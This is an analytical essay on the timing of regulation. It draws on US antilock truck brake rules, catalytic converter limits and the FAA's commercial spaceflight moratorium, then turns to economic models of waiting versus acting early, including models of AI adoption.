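The failure rates in the table are not strictly comparable, because the spot checks counted devices that were out of action on a given day, while the trial counted parts replaced over two years. The trial looks worse if maintenance for ordinary wear is included, since 63% of the tractors needed some antilock maintenance of this kind. Most of this was inspection or adjustment, and the maintenance cost less than a twentieth of a cent per mile. NHTSA said the 19 failures fell within the range of 4 to 20 that European data had led it to expect. But the European rate of one or two failures per 1,000 vehicles a month implies only 5 to 10 failures among 200 tractors over two years. The devices may therefore have been less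 reliable in American than in European service, though still far better than in the 1970s.

The American Trucking Associations, which represents hauliers, still objected that devices failed more often in real use than in the trial and that too many new trucks arrived with faulty ones. NHTSA's best answer was probably that failures had become much less dangerous. The new rule did not require the aggressive front brakes of the 1970s, so a truck with a broken antilock device would usually brake like a truck without one. A safety device can be ready for use despite a higher failure rate if its failures are less dangerous.

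Standard 121 had set a result and left manufacturers to find a device to achieve it. The 1995 rule required the device itself, which NHTSA defined by its function of sensing how the wheels are turning and adjusting the brakes in response. The agency also added one test for tractors, which had to make three hard stops on a slippery curve. It explained that a rule based only on results would require impractical testing at many speeds and loads and on many surfaces. NHTSA could be more prescriptive because there was by then an established remedy.

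Antilock brakes brought a modest safety benefit. Heavy Duty Trucking's *ABS Accounts for 3% Crash Reduction* (2010) reports NHTSA's later estimate that antilock brakes on the tractor reduced police-reported crashes of tractor-trailers by about 3%. NHTSA had estimated about 168,000 such crashes in 1992, so this would mean roughly 5,000 fewer a year once all tractors had the brakes. The 22 years between the two rules were not all avoidable delay, because the early devices did not work well enough. A fairer comparison is with the European countries that required antilock brakes on new types of heavy truck from October 1991, more than five years before the American rule took effect.

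### Requiring a remedy that does not exist yet

Technology-forcing rules are deliberately set before the means of complying with them exist. The usual argument for them is that firms control much of the evidence about what is possible, and a firm that doesn't want a rule has little reason to show that it could comply.

The best-known example is the American limit on car exhaust. *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (D.C. Circuit, 1973) recounts its early history. In the 1960s federal law tied emission limits to what was already feasible, and the technology advanced little. The health secretary told Congress in 1967 that it had "tended to meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand". In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay emission controls, and the companies settled.

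In 1970 Congress required 1975 model cars to emit at least 90% less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than the limits for 1970 models allowed. Manufacturers could ask the EPA for a one-year delay if they had tried in good faith and the technology was still unavailable, a provision one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". Congress also commissioned the National Academy of Sciences to study whether the limits were feasible, so that the EPA would not have to rely entirely on the companies' account.

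Five manufacturers asked for the delay in 1972, and the EPA refused. It had data from 500 test cars. Only one had met both limits, and none with a complete 1975 control system had gone the 50,000 miles for which the limits had to hold. The agency therefore made a forecast:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The deterioration factor measures how much dirtier the exhaust gets as the car and its catalytic converter age. For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, the EPA used an average of 0.80, which means the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy had used 2.5. If a car emitted 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles, the EPA's factor would predict 0.24 grams per mile at 50,000 miles, and the Academy's would predict 0.75. The legal limit was 0.41, so the choice of factor could determine whether the technology counted as available.

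The forecast for General Motors was even weaker. The company had done little testing with the type of catalyst the EPA thought best, so the agency took emissions from a General Motors car with no converter and applied efficiency figures that came mostly from Ford cars. The forecasts for the three big companies therefore rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car.

The D.C. Circuit rejected the companies' argument that the technology had to exist when they applied, because engineers could keep improving it before production began. The court allowed the EPA to forecast but wrote that "one must distinguish between prediction and prophecy". To override the companies' test results with a forecast, the agency had to show that its method was reliable. The EPA had not explained several of its assumptions or estimated its margin of error, so the court told it to reconsider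 within 60 days.

The judges also compared the harm of wrongly refusing a delay with the harm of wrongly granting one. An EPA official had argued that a wrongful refusal was the safer error, because the agency could relax the limits later if nobody met them. The court thought a late relaxation would punish the company that had done most to comply. Cleaner cars of that period drove worse, so if Ford met the limits and the EPA then relaxed them for General Motors, Ford would be selling the less attractive car. Granting the delay would do little environmental harm by comparison, since 1974 models already had much lower emissions than uncontrolled cars. Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the outcome but said he lacked the technical knowledge to assess the EPA's calculations. He would have required the agency to let opponents challenge its methods before it decided.

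The EPA then granted the extra year but set interim limits, and most 1975-model American cars had catalytic converters. Congress later postponed the full reductions to the start of the 1980s. Forcing the technology worked in that the device reached the market on time, but the companies were right that the original limits were too ambitious for 1975.

It helped that catalytic converters already existed and that the open questions were about their durability and performance. California's electric car mandate, by contrast, depended on battery prices that expert panels repeatedly found out of reach. Lead ruins the catalyst, and carmakers could not change the fuel supply themselves, so the EPA required suitable petrol to be generally available by July 1974. According to a court opinion in the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), the agency also banned leaded petrol in cars with converters. Finally,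 a company could hope for only one extra year, which gave it much less reason to stop work than an open-ended review would have.

A catalytic converter that wore out early would usually increase a car's emissions but not affect its braking. The truck brake rule also pushed manufacturers beyond their existing products and used a device with a record in other vehicles, but brake failures could kill people immediately. Technology-forcing is therefore easier to justify when the required device can fail without putting people in immediate danger, or when the rule begins with a small trial to find faults before every new vehicle has the device.

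### Consensus standards as a sign of readiness

A consensus standard is the clearest sign that specialists agree on how to build or test something. In the 1995 truck rule, NHTSA replaced the test that the court had criticised with one that specified a reference tyre and a friction measurement published by ASTM, a standards body. The curve test used a trailer without brakes, which matched a procedure from SAE, the automotive engineers' society. Manufacturers could then reproduce the government's test much more closely than in 1975.

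Britain's Regulatory Horizons Council, in *Closing the gap* (2022), recommended that officials consider standards and guidance before legislating, partly because these are easier to revise. It also warned that established companies know the regulatory system best and may use that knowledge to protect themselves from newcomers. The same companies often supply many of the experts on standards committees.

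The absence of a standard is harder to interpret than its presence. Specialists may disagree because the technology is still changing, or firms may have no reason to finish a text that would make a rule easier to write. American production of antilock brakes collapsed after 1978, which suggests that firms can quickly lose interest in a remedy when no rule is coming. A regulator can find out which explanation applies by announcing a date for a rule and saying what it will require if no standard is ready. That fallback must be workable, because if a legislature passes a law that relies on unwritten standards, as the European Union did for AI, a slow committee can delay the law too.

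### Automated driving

Regulators of driverless cars mainly lack a way to test how well the whole system drives. They need such a test because they can't make driving software safe by requiring a single part. In an advance notice of December 2020, NHTSA said a federal safety standard for automated driving systems might be premature. It asked for comments on how it could assess four functions: sensing the surroundings, interpreting them, planning a route through them and controlling the car.

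NHTSA's reluctance was reasonable given its experience with truck brakes. A standard written in 2020 would have had to specify tests before anyone knew which ones predicted safe driving. The behaviour rules that the government was developing by July 2026 could start with narrower requirements, such as keeping clear of an ambulance. Officials could probably write and check a test for that one behaviour long before they can certify that a car drives safely in general.

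## The US attempt to test commercial spaceflight for readiness

In 2020, NHTSA could have written a standard for automated driving but chose to wait. The FAA, which licenses commercial launches, had less choice about private spacecraft because Congress barred it in 2004 from making most rules to protect the people on board. In 2015, Congress ordered the agency to name measurements that might show when the industry was ready for such rules. The FAA produced a list, but official bodies have since concluded that the industry was not ready, that it was ready, and that it was still at an early stage.

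### The learning period

The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 gave the Department of Transportation, acting through the FAA, authority over the safety of people aboard private spacecraft, but withheld most of that authority for eight years. SpaceShipOne had become the first private spacecraft to carry a person into space only that June. *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (Ligor, Miller and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation RAND, drew on interviews with people who had helped to draft the later 2015 law. It concluded that Congress wanted to give companies time to learn how different designs affected safety, and feared that early rules would limit what they could try. This moratorium on regulation is therefore usually called the "learning period".

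While the moratorium on passenger safety rules lasts, passengers fly by informed consent. The operator must tell them in writing about the risks of spaceflight and the safety record of its vehicle, and must say that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Passengers and operators also waive claims against each other. The FAA still protects people on the ground, and it sets some requirements for crew because their mistakes could endanger the public.

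Under an exception to the moratorium, the FAA may restrict a design feature or operating practice that has killed or seriously injured someone on board, or that contributed to an event with a high risk of doing so. It must describe the incident that justifies the rule, so it cannot use the exception to address a foreseeable fault before such an event occurs. By May 2025, only the 2014 break-up of SpaceShipTwo had qualified, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FAA made no rule in response, and the accident investigators had not recommended one.

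Congress has moved the end date seven times.

| Moratorium due to end | Law that set the date |
|---|---|
| Late 2012 | Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 |
| 1 October 2015 | FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 |
| 1 October 2023 | Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 |
| 1 January, 9 March and 11 May 2024 | Three short extensions, one after another |
| 1 January 2025 | A further extension in 2024 |
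| 1 January 2028 | Defence authorisation act of December 2024 |

In 2012 the industry asked for more time because its vehicles were late and had flown too little to base rules on, SpaceNews reported. This was a fair point, and it exposed a flaw in the original law, which measured the learning period in years even though companies learn from flights. The Congressional Research Service counts 15 licensed or permitted flights with people on board from 2004 to the end of 2020, then 27 more by June 2024. The total had reached 51 by May 2025. If Congress had set the learning period at 50 flights, it would have ended at about that time, with no need for extensions during the years when there were few flights.

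### The FAA's indicators

The 2015 law called for "key industry metrics that might indicate readiness" for a safety framework "that may include regulations". Congress did not define the metrics or the framework, and the words "might" and "may" gave the FAA considerable discretion. The law also required regular reports on voluntary standards and an independent review, for which the FAA hired RAND.

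The FAA delivered its list in October 2017, more than a year late. The agency described a safety framework as any combination of standards, guidance, good practice and regulation, which industry could lead alone or jointly with the government. It grouped 22 measurements, which it called "indicators", into three sets. The first covered the industry's readiness, the second its progress in building a safety framework, and the third the FAA's own readiness. The table condenses the indicators and compares the FAA's assessment of each area with RAND's, which was based on research in 2022.

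| Area | What the indicators cover | FAA, 2017 | Ligor and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Industry readiness** | | | |
| Purpose of flights | How far people fly for adventure, for work or as transport | Hundreds of people signed up, mainly for adventure | Passengers still flying almost entirely for adventure |
| Size and complexity | Number of operators, number with similar vehicles, suppliers, operations abroad | No active American operator | Three operators, none launching people from abroad |
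| Safety | Signs of unsafe operation, trouble finding customers, insurers' willingness to cover flights | Too little flying to judge | One catastrophic failure in 30 flights, strong demand, little known about insurance |
| **Progress on a safety framework** | | | |
| Safety reporting | Reporting inside companies, data shared between them | No industry-wide system | Little outside knowledge of company systems, disagreement about how much companies share |
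| Consensus standards | Agreement on top-level standards, then on priority areas, then on a full set | None accepted across the industry | Some published, no single set adopted |
| Compliance | Checks by the company or a third party | No standards to comply with | Little or no evidence |
| **Agency readiness** | | | |
| Authority | Status of the moratorium | Enough to support an industry-led framework, not to lead one | Unchanged |
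| Expertise | Work on standards, published advice, experience with safety frameworks | Skills in place, more staff possibly needed later | Too few resources for a larger role |

Regulators seldom include themselves in such a test. The FAA did, and it was right to, because an industry can be ready for a rule that nobody at the agency has time to write. But one of the indicators of the agency's readiness, the status of the moratorium, is circular because it can't help Congress decide whether to end the moratorium.

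The most important of the premises behind the FAA's indicators was that the public would demand more safety as spaceflight moved from adventure to work and then to transport. People who want an adventure can consider the risks and decide not to fly. People who fly for their job have less choice, and people who need to get from New York to Tokyo will expect the kind of protection they get on an airliner. The FAA concluded that once space travel becomes transportation, the federal government will probably need a regulatory role, partly because the public and other countries will expect one. It thought industry could take the lead until then.

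This is a sensible account of when passengers need protection, because informed consent means less when people have little real choice. But it doesn't cover whether anyone knows how to write a good rule. The hazards of a purely recreational industry could be well understood and cheap to fix, while a transport industry could still be unsure how to make its vehicles safe.

The premise was also hard to apply. In 2017 the FAA thought suborbital transport was most likely decades away, so the premise alone would have kept the government out of passenger safety for that long. Six years later the agency declared the industry ready, although private passengers were still flying for adventure. It is also unclear who counts as flying for work. Ligor and colleagues could not tell whether the FAA meant to include the crew. SpaceX was by then carrying government astronauts to the International Space Station,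 which seems much like traveling for work, although NASA sets its own safety requirements for those flights.

Other indicators could support opposite conclusions. Evidence of unsafe operation might show that the industry needs rules, or that its technology is still too immature for them. A clean safety record might show that the industry is mature enough to regulate, or that it doesn't need regulating. The FAA never specified which interpretation it intended. It wrote that the indicators were not necessarily "pass/fail" and that this gave Congress the greatest flexibility in deciding when and how to act.

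### RAND's assessment

From May to December 2022, the RAND team reviewed published evidence and interviewed officials, companies, standards bodies and other experts. The FAA paid for the study, and most interviews cited in the indicators chapter were with government officials. The companies treated their safety practices as proprietary, so the researchers could not examine them directly.

Ligor and colleagues checked whether the 22 indicators were specific, measurable, actionable, reliable and tied to a date, a common test of a good indicator. Some met some of these criteria, but many did not. The FAA had often not defined its terms or explained who would collect the data. None of the indicators had a target that would show readiness, so nobody could measure the industry's progress towards one.

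The researchers then asked interviewees where they would set the threshold, and hardly anyone could answer. One said that a regulator might want to know whether a million people were flying in space or just three, and that the actual number was closer to three. Interviewees also tended to judge the industry's size by the number of flights or passengers, while the FAA's indicators counted companies. The interviewees' measure seems better, because ten companies that each fly once a year put fewer people at risk, and probably learn less, than one company that flies every week.

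Most interviewees did not think a yes-or-no answer on readiness was the right approach. Several considered it reasonable to start with data-reporting duties and performance-based requirements for things like fire suppression, emergency exits and crew restraints. Interviewees saw prescriptive rules on vehicle design as inappropriate because the vehicles differed so much and were still changing. One official asked how anyone could regulate something that did not exist yet. But a regulator can require a way to put out fires on both capsules and winged rocket planes without favoring either design.

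The indicators for consensus standards were more problematic because companies could influence the result. A company might want to develop standards to prevent accidents that would frighten away customers. But a finished set of standards might also convince the FAA that the industry was ready for regulation, which gave companies a reason not to finish. The FAA had also suggested that a successful industry-led framework could reduce the need for government involvement, so the same progress could count for or against a rule. Ligor and colleagues pointed out that someone would have to decide which way it counted before anyone could interpret the indicator, and thought the industry had agreed on too few standards to make that decision yet.

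RAND also argued that readiness depends on more than standards and metrics. It adapted a framework from a 2018 paper on regulatory and market readiness levels by Peter Kobos and colleagues, which others had used in the energy sector, and added five factors:

- whether companies have access to the regulatory process and understand it;
- how certain they can be about future regulation;
- whether a rule could support both public safety and the development of the technology;
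- what the rule would mean for the environment, costs and security;
- whether the rule is politically and socially acceptable enough to pass.

These factors include some that were missing from the FAA's list, especially certainty. A company can't easily design for rules when it doesn't know whether they are two years away or ten, and by 2023 the moratorium's end date had already moved twice. But these factors have no thresholds either, and two of them depend heavily on Congress, so a senator using them to decide whether to extend the moratorium would partly be assessing what the Senate itself intended to do.

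RAND advised Congress to let the moratorium expire. It also recommended that work on voluntary standards continue, that the FAA set up committees with industry to prepare for rulemaking, and that the agency get more resources. It did not recommend any particular rule or say when one would be appropriate. RAND considered the FAA and the industry ready to begin the work that leads to rules, which is a much lower standard than being ready to comply with them.

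### Three verdicts

The Transportation Secretary gave the first verdict in February 2019, telling Congress that, judging by the FAA's list of indicators, no part of commercial human spaceflight was ready to move to a framework that might include regulation. In January 2022 the FAA reviewed several of the indicators again and drew no conclusion about readiness. In September 2023 it told Congress that it "believes both the industry and the agency are ready" to develop and move to a new framework.

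The third verdict came in April 2025 from the committee the FAA set up to gather industry's advice on future rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026), the committee found the existing safety frameworks appropriate because the industry "remains in an early development phase". It saw no urgent need for a new framework. The FAA's *Human Space Flight Occupant Safety Aerospace Rulemaking Committee Membership List* (2023) lists one co-chair from the agency and one from Axiom Space, a company developing a private space station. Members came from Virgin Galactic, Boeing and Sierra Space, among others.

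The facts had changed between the first two verdicts. In 2019 only one operator had flown people under an FAA licence, and by 2023 three had. *Commercial Space Transportation* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, records one launch or re-entry with people on board in 2019, one in 2020, 11 in 2021, 9 in 2022 and 12 in 2023. The industry had also published some standards. An official could reasonably have changed their mind on this evidence, but without targets nobody could show that the growth was enough.

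A change in the facts explains the third verdict less well, since companies continued to fly people after 2023 and no passenger had died. The bodies seem to have disagreed because they compared the industry with different things. It had grown a great deal relative to its own past, but it was still tiny relative to aviation, and every operator flew a different kind of vehicle. The FAA and the committee also answered different questions, since an industry can be ready for a new framework without urgently needing one. The list of indicators did not specify which comparison or question to use, and the committee recommended replacing the list.

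The industry's advisers on the Commercial Space Transportation Advisory Committee had already criticised the second verdict in draft (COMSTAC, 2023). They objected that the FAA had called the industry ready without providing the metrics or methods behind that judgement. They said that only three companies had flown people, that their vehicles were dissimilar, and that flights could take decades to become routine. Every American company then flying people had a seat on the committee, and all considered the learning period crucial.

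COMSTAC was right that nobody could check the FAA's conclusion. Nobody could check the 2019 verdict either or, as far as the indicators go, COMSTAC's own position. According to slides published by the FAA (2019), COMSTAC found the industry "aligned and making progress" on the FAA's vision of a safety framework in May 2019, three months after the agency had found the industry not ready. Evidence of progress then supported leaving the industry to run its own framework, but by 2023 similar evidence supported ending the moratorium, and COMSTAC emphasised how little data there was.

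The vague indicators suited several groups. Congress could extend or end the moratorium without contradicting a test it had ordered, and the FAA could change its conclusion without changing the test. Companies avoided committing to a number that might later count against them. Ligor and colleagues report that most of those consulted on the indicators had little interest in agreeing on targets in advance, and some interviewees suspected that the vagueness was deliberate. The vagueness also had an innocent explanation, which is that no American company was flying customers in 2017, so any target would have been largely a guess.

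Operators probably gained the most, because every argument about readiness so far has ended in another extension. When the FAA decided in 2023 that the industry was ready, it had no agreed measurement to support its case against companies that disagreed. The indicators also gave passengers no way to know when the government would start to protect them.

### What a firmer test would have needed

The FAA was closer to a usable test than the criticism suggests. Its indicators for standards form a series of steps, from agreement on top-level performance standards, to standards in high-priority areas, to a full set. The purposes of flight also form a sequence. To turn these sequences into what Kobos and colleagues call levels of regulatory readiness, the FAA would have had to define when the industry reached each step and what kind of rule that step would justify.

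For spaceflight, a duty to report accidents and near misses could have begun when the first paying passengers flew. Requirements for fire suppression and emergency exits could have followed once several companies had flown passengers. Prescriptive rules on vehicle design could have waited until most operators used similar vehicles, which might never happen. Members of Congress could then have debated these thresholds, which would have been more useful than debating whether the whole industry was mature.

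The FAA would also have had to choose triggers that companies could not easily delay. A company can slow down a standards committee without losing much, but if it stopped flying customers to stay below a threshold, it would lose the revenue from those flights. A count of flights is therefore a more reliable trigger than a count of standards, and anyone with access to launch records could check it.

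A flight count would still have to account for differences between designs. By April 2025, SpaceShipTwo had made 20 of the 36 American suborbital flights in the FAA's safety record, and lessons from its wings and release from a carrier aircraft may not apply to a capsule on top of a rocket. Congress could have required a minimum number of flights for each of two or three vehicle types. The learning period was meant to produce lessons for rule-writers, so such a minimum could serve its purpose even though fifty flights without an accident would not show that a spacecraft was nearly as safe as an airliner.

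### Whether to extend it again

Companies that want a longer moratorium argue that early rules could make passengers less safe. A senior SpaceX executive told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that premature rules "risk freezing the industry at an early stage" and could slow the development of safer technology. There are few vehicles to learn from, and rules that suit one might not suit another. Supporters of an extension also argue that voluntary standards should come first because regulations will draw on them.

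This last argument is weaker than it looks. The industry has had since 2004 to write standards, but in 2023 the FAA described the industry's progress as "not as advanced as expected". The agency suspected that the lack of regulation was partly to blame, since rules would give standards writers requirements to work towards. RAND also did not find that the moratorium itself had helped standards develop. American makers of antilock brakes lost interest in them once no rule was coming, and spaceflight companies may have had a similar reason to put off writing standards.

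The 2025 committee suggested instead that standards had developed slowly to match "the minimal growth of the industry", and that significant learning was still taking place. Yet in 2023 COMSTAC had credited informed consent with enabling "rapid growth and innovation". Both descriptions are defensible, because the number of flights has risen quickly from almost nothing. But it is hard to argue both that growth has been rapid enough to prove the moratorium works and that there has been too little growth to write standards.

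The FAA's staff shortage is a better argument for delay. COMSTAC warned in 2023 that the agency already had a backlog of launch licence applications and that work on passenger safety might make it worse. GAO found that the agency had received too few suitable candidates for four of the ten human spaceflight positions it was trying to fill. The Department of Transportation had requested $42.8 million for commercial space operations for the 2023 financial year and received $37.9 million. But the moratorium contributes to this problem. One official told RAND that uncertainty about another extension made it harder for the FAA to commit resources to passenger safety, so postponing the rules because the agency was unprepared could prolong its lack of preparation.

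The FAA could also have to write rules in a hurry. The moratorium has an exception for serious accidents, so the agency could act after a disaster, and the public would probably demand it. Some of those involved would prefer rules prepared slowly with the industry's help to rules written in the weeks after a crash.

The FAA would not have to issue any rules if the moratorium lapsed, as COMSTAC noted in 2023. The agency has said that it would regulate only as far as necessary and would write performance-based rules, which should cause fewer problems for unusual designs. Any proposal would still require public comment. Companies might reasonably worry that the prospect of rules would affect their designs and investors, but this seems a smaller problem than leaving the agency unable to propose even a basic requirement for emergency exits. The case for ending the moratorium is therefore stronger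 than the case for detailed regulation.

In November 2026 the moratorium was still due to end on 1 January 2028, and Congress had not decided whether to extend it again. Earlier bills would have kept it in place until 2031 or for five years after they became law. The FAA now has less formal contact with the industry than it had in 2023, because its rulemaking committee ended after delivering its report and the agency terminated COMSTAC in 2025. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FAA has no formal body for receiving industry advice, although the rulemaking committee had recommended a permanent one.

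Even if the moratorium ends on time, passengers may wait several more years for a rule. In 2023 the FAA expected the rulemaking to take about five years from the start of the committee, which had 18 months to report, leaving roughly three and a half years for the remaining steps. If the agency starts drafting only in January 2028, a final rule would arrive in about mid-2031, 27 years after Congress first gave it the authority. The agency could save time by preparing a draft in advance, but it wouldn't know whether Congress would move the moratorium's end date again.

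Some companies and other interested parties would rather judge each proposed rule by its benefits and costs than try to determine whether the industry is ready. The FAA would have to estimate both for any passenger-safety rule anyway.

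## Weighing the cost of waiting against the cost of acting early

Comparing benefits and costs can also help a regulator decide when to act. Two technologies might have the same accident record, equally settled designs and equally good safety measures, yet it could be right to regulate one now and leave the other for years because a mistake would do more harm in one case. No signal of maturity measures that harm, so regulators can't set a date from these signals alone.

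### A two-period model

Suppose a technology is dangerous with probability p. A regulator can impose a rule now or wait one period. Imposing it now costs C, which covers everything society gives up because of the rule, including products that never reach the market. If the regulator waits and the technology is dangerous, it does harm D in the meantime. The regulator then learns whether the technology is dangerous and imposes the rule only if it is. By then the technology is more entrenched, so the rule costs k times as much.

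Acting now costs C whatever happens. Waiting costs p(D + kC) on average, so acting now is better when:

C < p(D + kC)

Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of proving dangerous. A rule would cost $10 million now, and waiting would allow $30 million in harm if the danger is real. A regulator that waits would impose the rule only if the danger is real. If the rule costs the same later, the expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × ($30 million + $10 million), or $8 million, so the regulator should wait. If entrenchment makes the later rule two and a half times as expensive, the expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × ($30 million + $25 million), or $11 million, so the regulator should act now, even though the evidence of danger is the same. Acting now is the better choice whenever the later rule would cost more than twice as much.

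Waiting has an 80% chance of avoiding an unnecessary rule, for an expected benefit of 8. It also has a 20% chance of leading to the harm, plus any extra cost of a late rule, for an expected loss of 6 when k is 1 and 9 when k is 2.5.

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open, and an ordinary cost-benefit test leaves it out. Suppose a dangerous technology would do another 30 of harm in the second period if nobody regulated it. A rule adopted now would prevent 12 of harm on average at a cost of 10, so it passes the test with a net benefit of 2, but waiting gives a net benefit of 4 when k = 1. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, cites the equivalent result for investment: a firm that can't undo an investment and is unsure of the payoff should generally require more than a positive expected value before it commits.

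*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also repeats a warning from earlier research that postponing a decision doesn't always create an option. The decision-maker needs a credible right to act later, a limit on the losses in the meantime, and a real choice when the time comes. The FAA has lacked a credible right to act later on passenger spaceflight, because Congress keeps extending the moratorium.

C and k are both hard to estimate. *Radical Optionality* describes the usual argument for waiting, which is that governments have often regulated new technologies badly and that heavy rules on nuclear energy arguably deprived the world of a great deal of cheap, clean power. If so, C can be far larger than the compliance costs that agencies normally count. The multiplier k quantifies Collingridge's claim that control becomes costlier as a technology spreads, but k can be below 1, as it was for California's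 electric car mandate once batteries became cheap.

### Changing the assumptions

In practice, waiting rarely shows reliably which technologies are dangerous. Suppose it exposes only a fraction s of the dangerous ones, and the rest go unregulated and each do another 30 of harm. With k = 1, waiting then costs 12 − 4s. If s is one half, this comes to 10, the same as acting now, and if s is any lower, the regulator should act now. False alarms also raise the cost of waiting. If every dangerous technology is exposed but a quarter of safe ones also look dangerous, unnecessary rules add 2 to the cost and again bring it to 10. The value of s depends on the type of harm. For driverless cars, it is much higher for injuries than for deaths.

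An early rule may also fit badly, because regulators know less when they write it. With k = 2.5, acting now was better than waiting by only 1. That advantage disappears if the early rule lets through more than 5 of the 30 units of first-period harm, even if the regulator can later repair the rule at no cost. The American truck brake rule of 1975 did worse, because it also created a new danger.

Irreversible harm favours acting early. Suppose the damage from the first period continues into the second and no later rule can stop it. With k = 1, the regulator should act now if this continuing damage exceeds 10. Very large harms can also justify acting now, even when they are unlikely. If D is 1,000 instead of 30, acting now is better whenever the probability of danger is above about 1%.

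Economists have studied the same trade-off in climate policy. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and the risk of sudden tipping points favour acting early. It also reports that irreversibility usually outweighs the value of waiting for information in realistic climate models.

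A regulator may also have a low-cost provisional measure available, such as a limit on the number of users. Suppose one costs 2, halves the first-period harm, and slows entrenchment so that k is 1.5 instead of 2.5. The total cost is 2 + 0.2 × (15 + 15), or 8, which is lower than the cost of a full rule now (10) or waiting (11). If the measure did not slow entrenchment, the total would be 10, the same as for the full rule. To improve on the full rule, a provisional measure therefore has to limit the cost of a later rule as well as reduce harm in the meantime.

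A full rule that is easy to repeal can do well for similar reasons. If only 4 of the rule's cost of 10 falls in the first period, and the regulator can drop the rule once the technology proves safe, acting now costs an average of 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2, which is less than the cost of waiting at either value of k.

### If society learns by waiting

The two-period model allows only one rule and one moment of learning. Economists have recently built fuller models, mostly with AI in mind. Their advice differs largely because they make different assumptions about where knowledge of harm comes from.

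*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents a model in which knowledge about a new technology's risks comes only with time. Each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses (a "disaster"). If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

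In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do least damage. They illustrate this by assuming a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, an average wait of 20 years for the disaster if it is, and a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that the technology is dangerous falls from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

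A better technology can spread more slowly for two reasons. Its potential for damage grows with its capabilities, and when future gains are very large, a short delay forfeits only a small part of their total value. The faster-improving technology gets its first users sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18 by the model's formula, but takes much longer to reach the riskiest sectors. The result also requires large damages, since faster improvement speeds up adoption when the harm is smaller than the technology's output.

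These figures depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to cover lesser harms too. They also make delay look less harmful by assuming that the technology improves at the same rate even when nobody uses it. But companies fund much of their research with money from customers or from investors who expect customers, so a long delay would probably slow improvement.

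### If society learns by use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that the value of waiting depends on whether knowledge comes from time alone or from use. In its two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of possible use that takes place in the first period, so regulators learn nothing about a technology's harms while nobody uses it.

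Suppose full use of a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but, if the technology is harmful, also does 30 of damage per period. Without any learning, full use is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below one in three. Now suppose that full use in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful and that society can easily stop. Ignoring discounting, full use in the first period is then worthwhile if the chance of harm is below one in two, because the loss lasts at most one period while the gain can continue into the second.

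If society can't stop using the technology, it is often best to start with partial use. At a 30% chance of harm, a planner who would otherwise have chosen full use should begin with about 58% of it. At 36%, a planner who would otherwise have refused should begin with about 44%. These figures come from the underlying payoffs because some formulas in the 2024 manuscript contain algebra errors. The table gives Gans's general results for first-period adoption, compared with a planner who can't learn at all. An optimist would adopt the technology on present evidence, and a pessimist would not.

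| Source of knowledge | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the technology | Faster | Slower for an optimist, possibly faster for a pessimist |
| Laboratory tests or time | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Neither assumption about learning suits every harm. Gans points out that laboratory tests work when laboratory conditions resemble real use, as they often do for medicines and physical products. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A test might show that a chatbot can write a school essay, but not how pupils will study once they all have chatbots. A regulator could reasonably keep a product off the market while testing for one hazard and still need real use to learn about another.

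In his newspaper column *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. But in his own model, a small experiment provides little information, because using the technology at 1% of its full level has only a 1% chance of revealing a harm.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that the first few users provide the most information, which makes small trials more likely to produce useful results. If certainty requires a million users, for example, a test on 10,000 might have a 10% chance of producing such results. In their model, the developer bears little of the harm that its product does to others and is more optimistic than the regulator.

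This optimism weakens the remedies that economists usually prefer. Making the developer pay for harm after it happens works if both sides agree about the risk, but an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases too much. The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance that corrects for the optimism, but it would have to know what the developer really believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimists in order to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the best policy has two stages:

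1. If the uncertainty about harm is low, the regulator allows full release. If it is high, the regulator requires a test and caps the number of users.
2. The regulator looks at the results and either approves wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

An earlier version of the paper by Guerreiro and colleagues concluded instead that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and recommended combining testing with liability for harm. Regulators should therefore be wary of treating either version's result as settled.

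The 2026 version also handles irreversible releases too simply. It models them by giving the second period no weight, so testing has no value and the regulator allows or forbids each product based on current evidence. But even if the first 10,000 users can never give a product up, their experience can still inform the decision about everyone else, as it does in Gans's model.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

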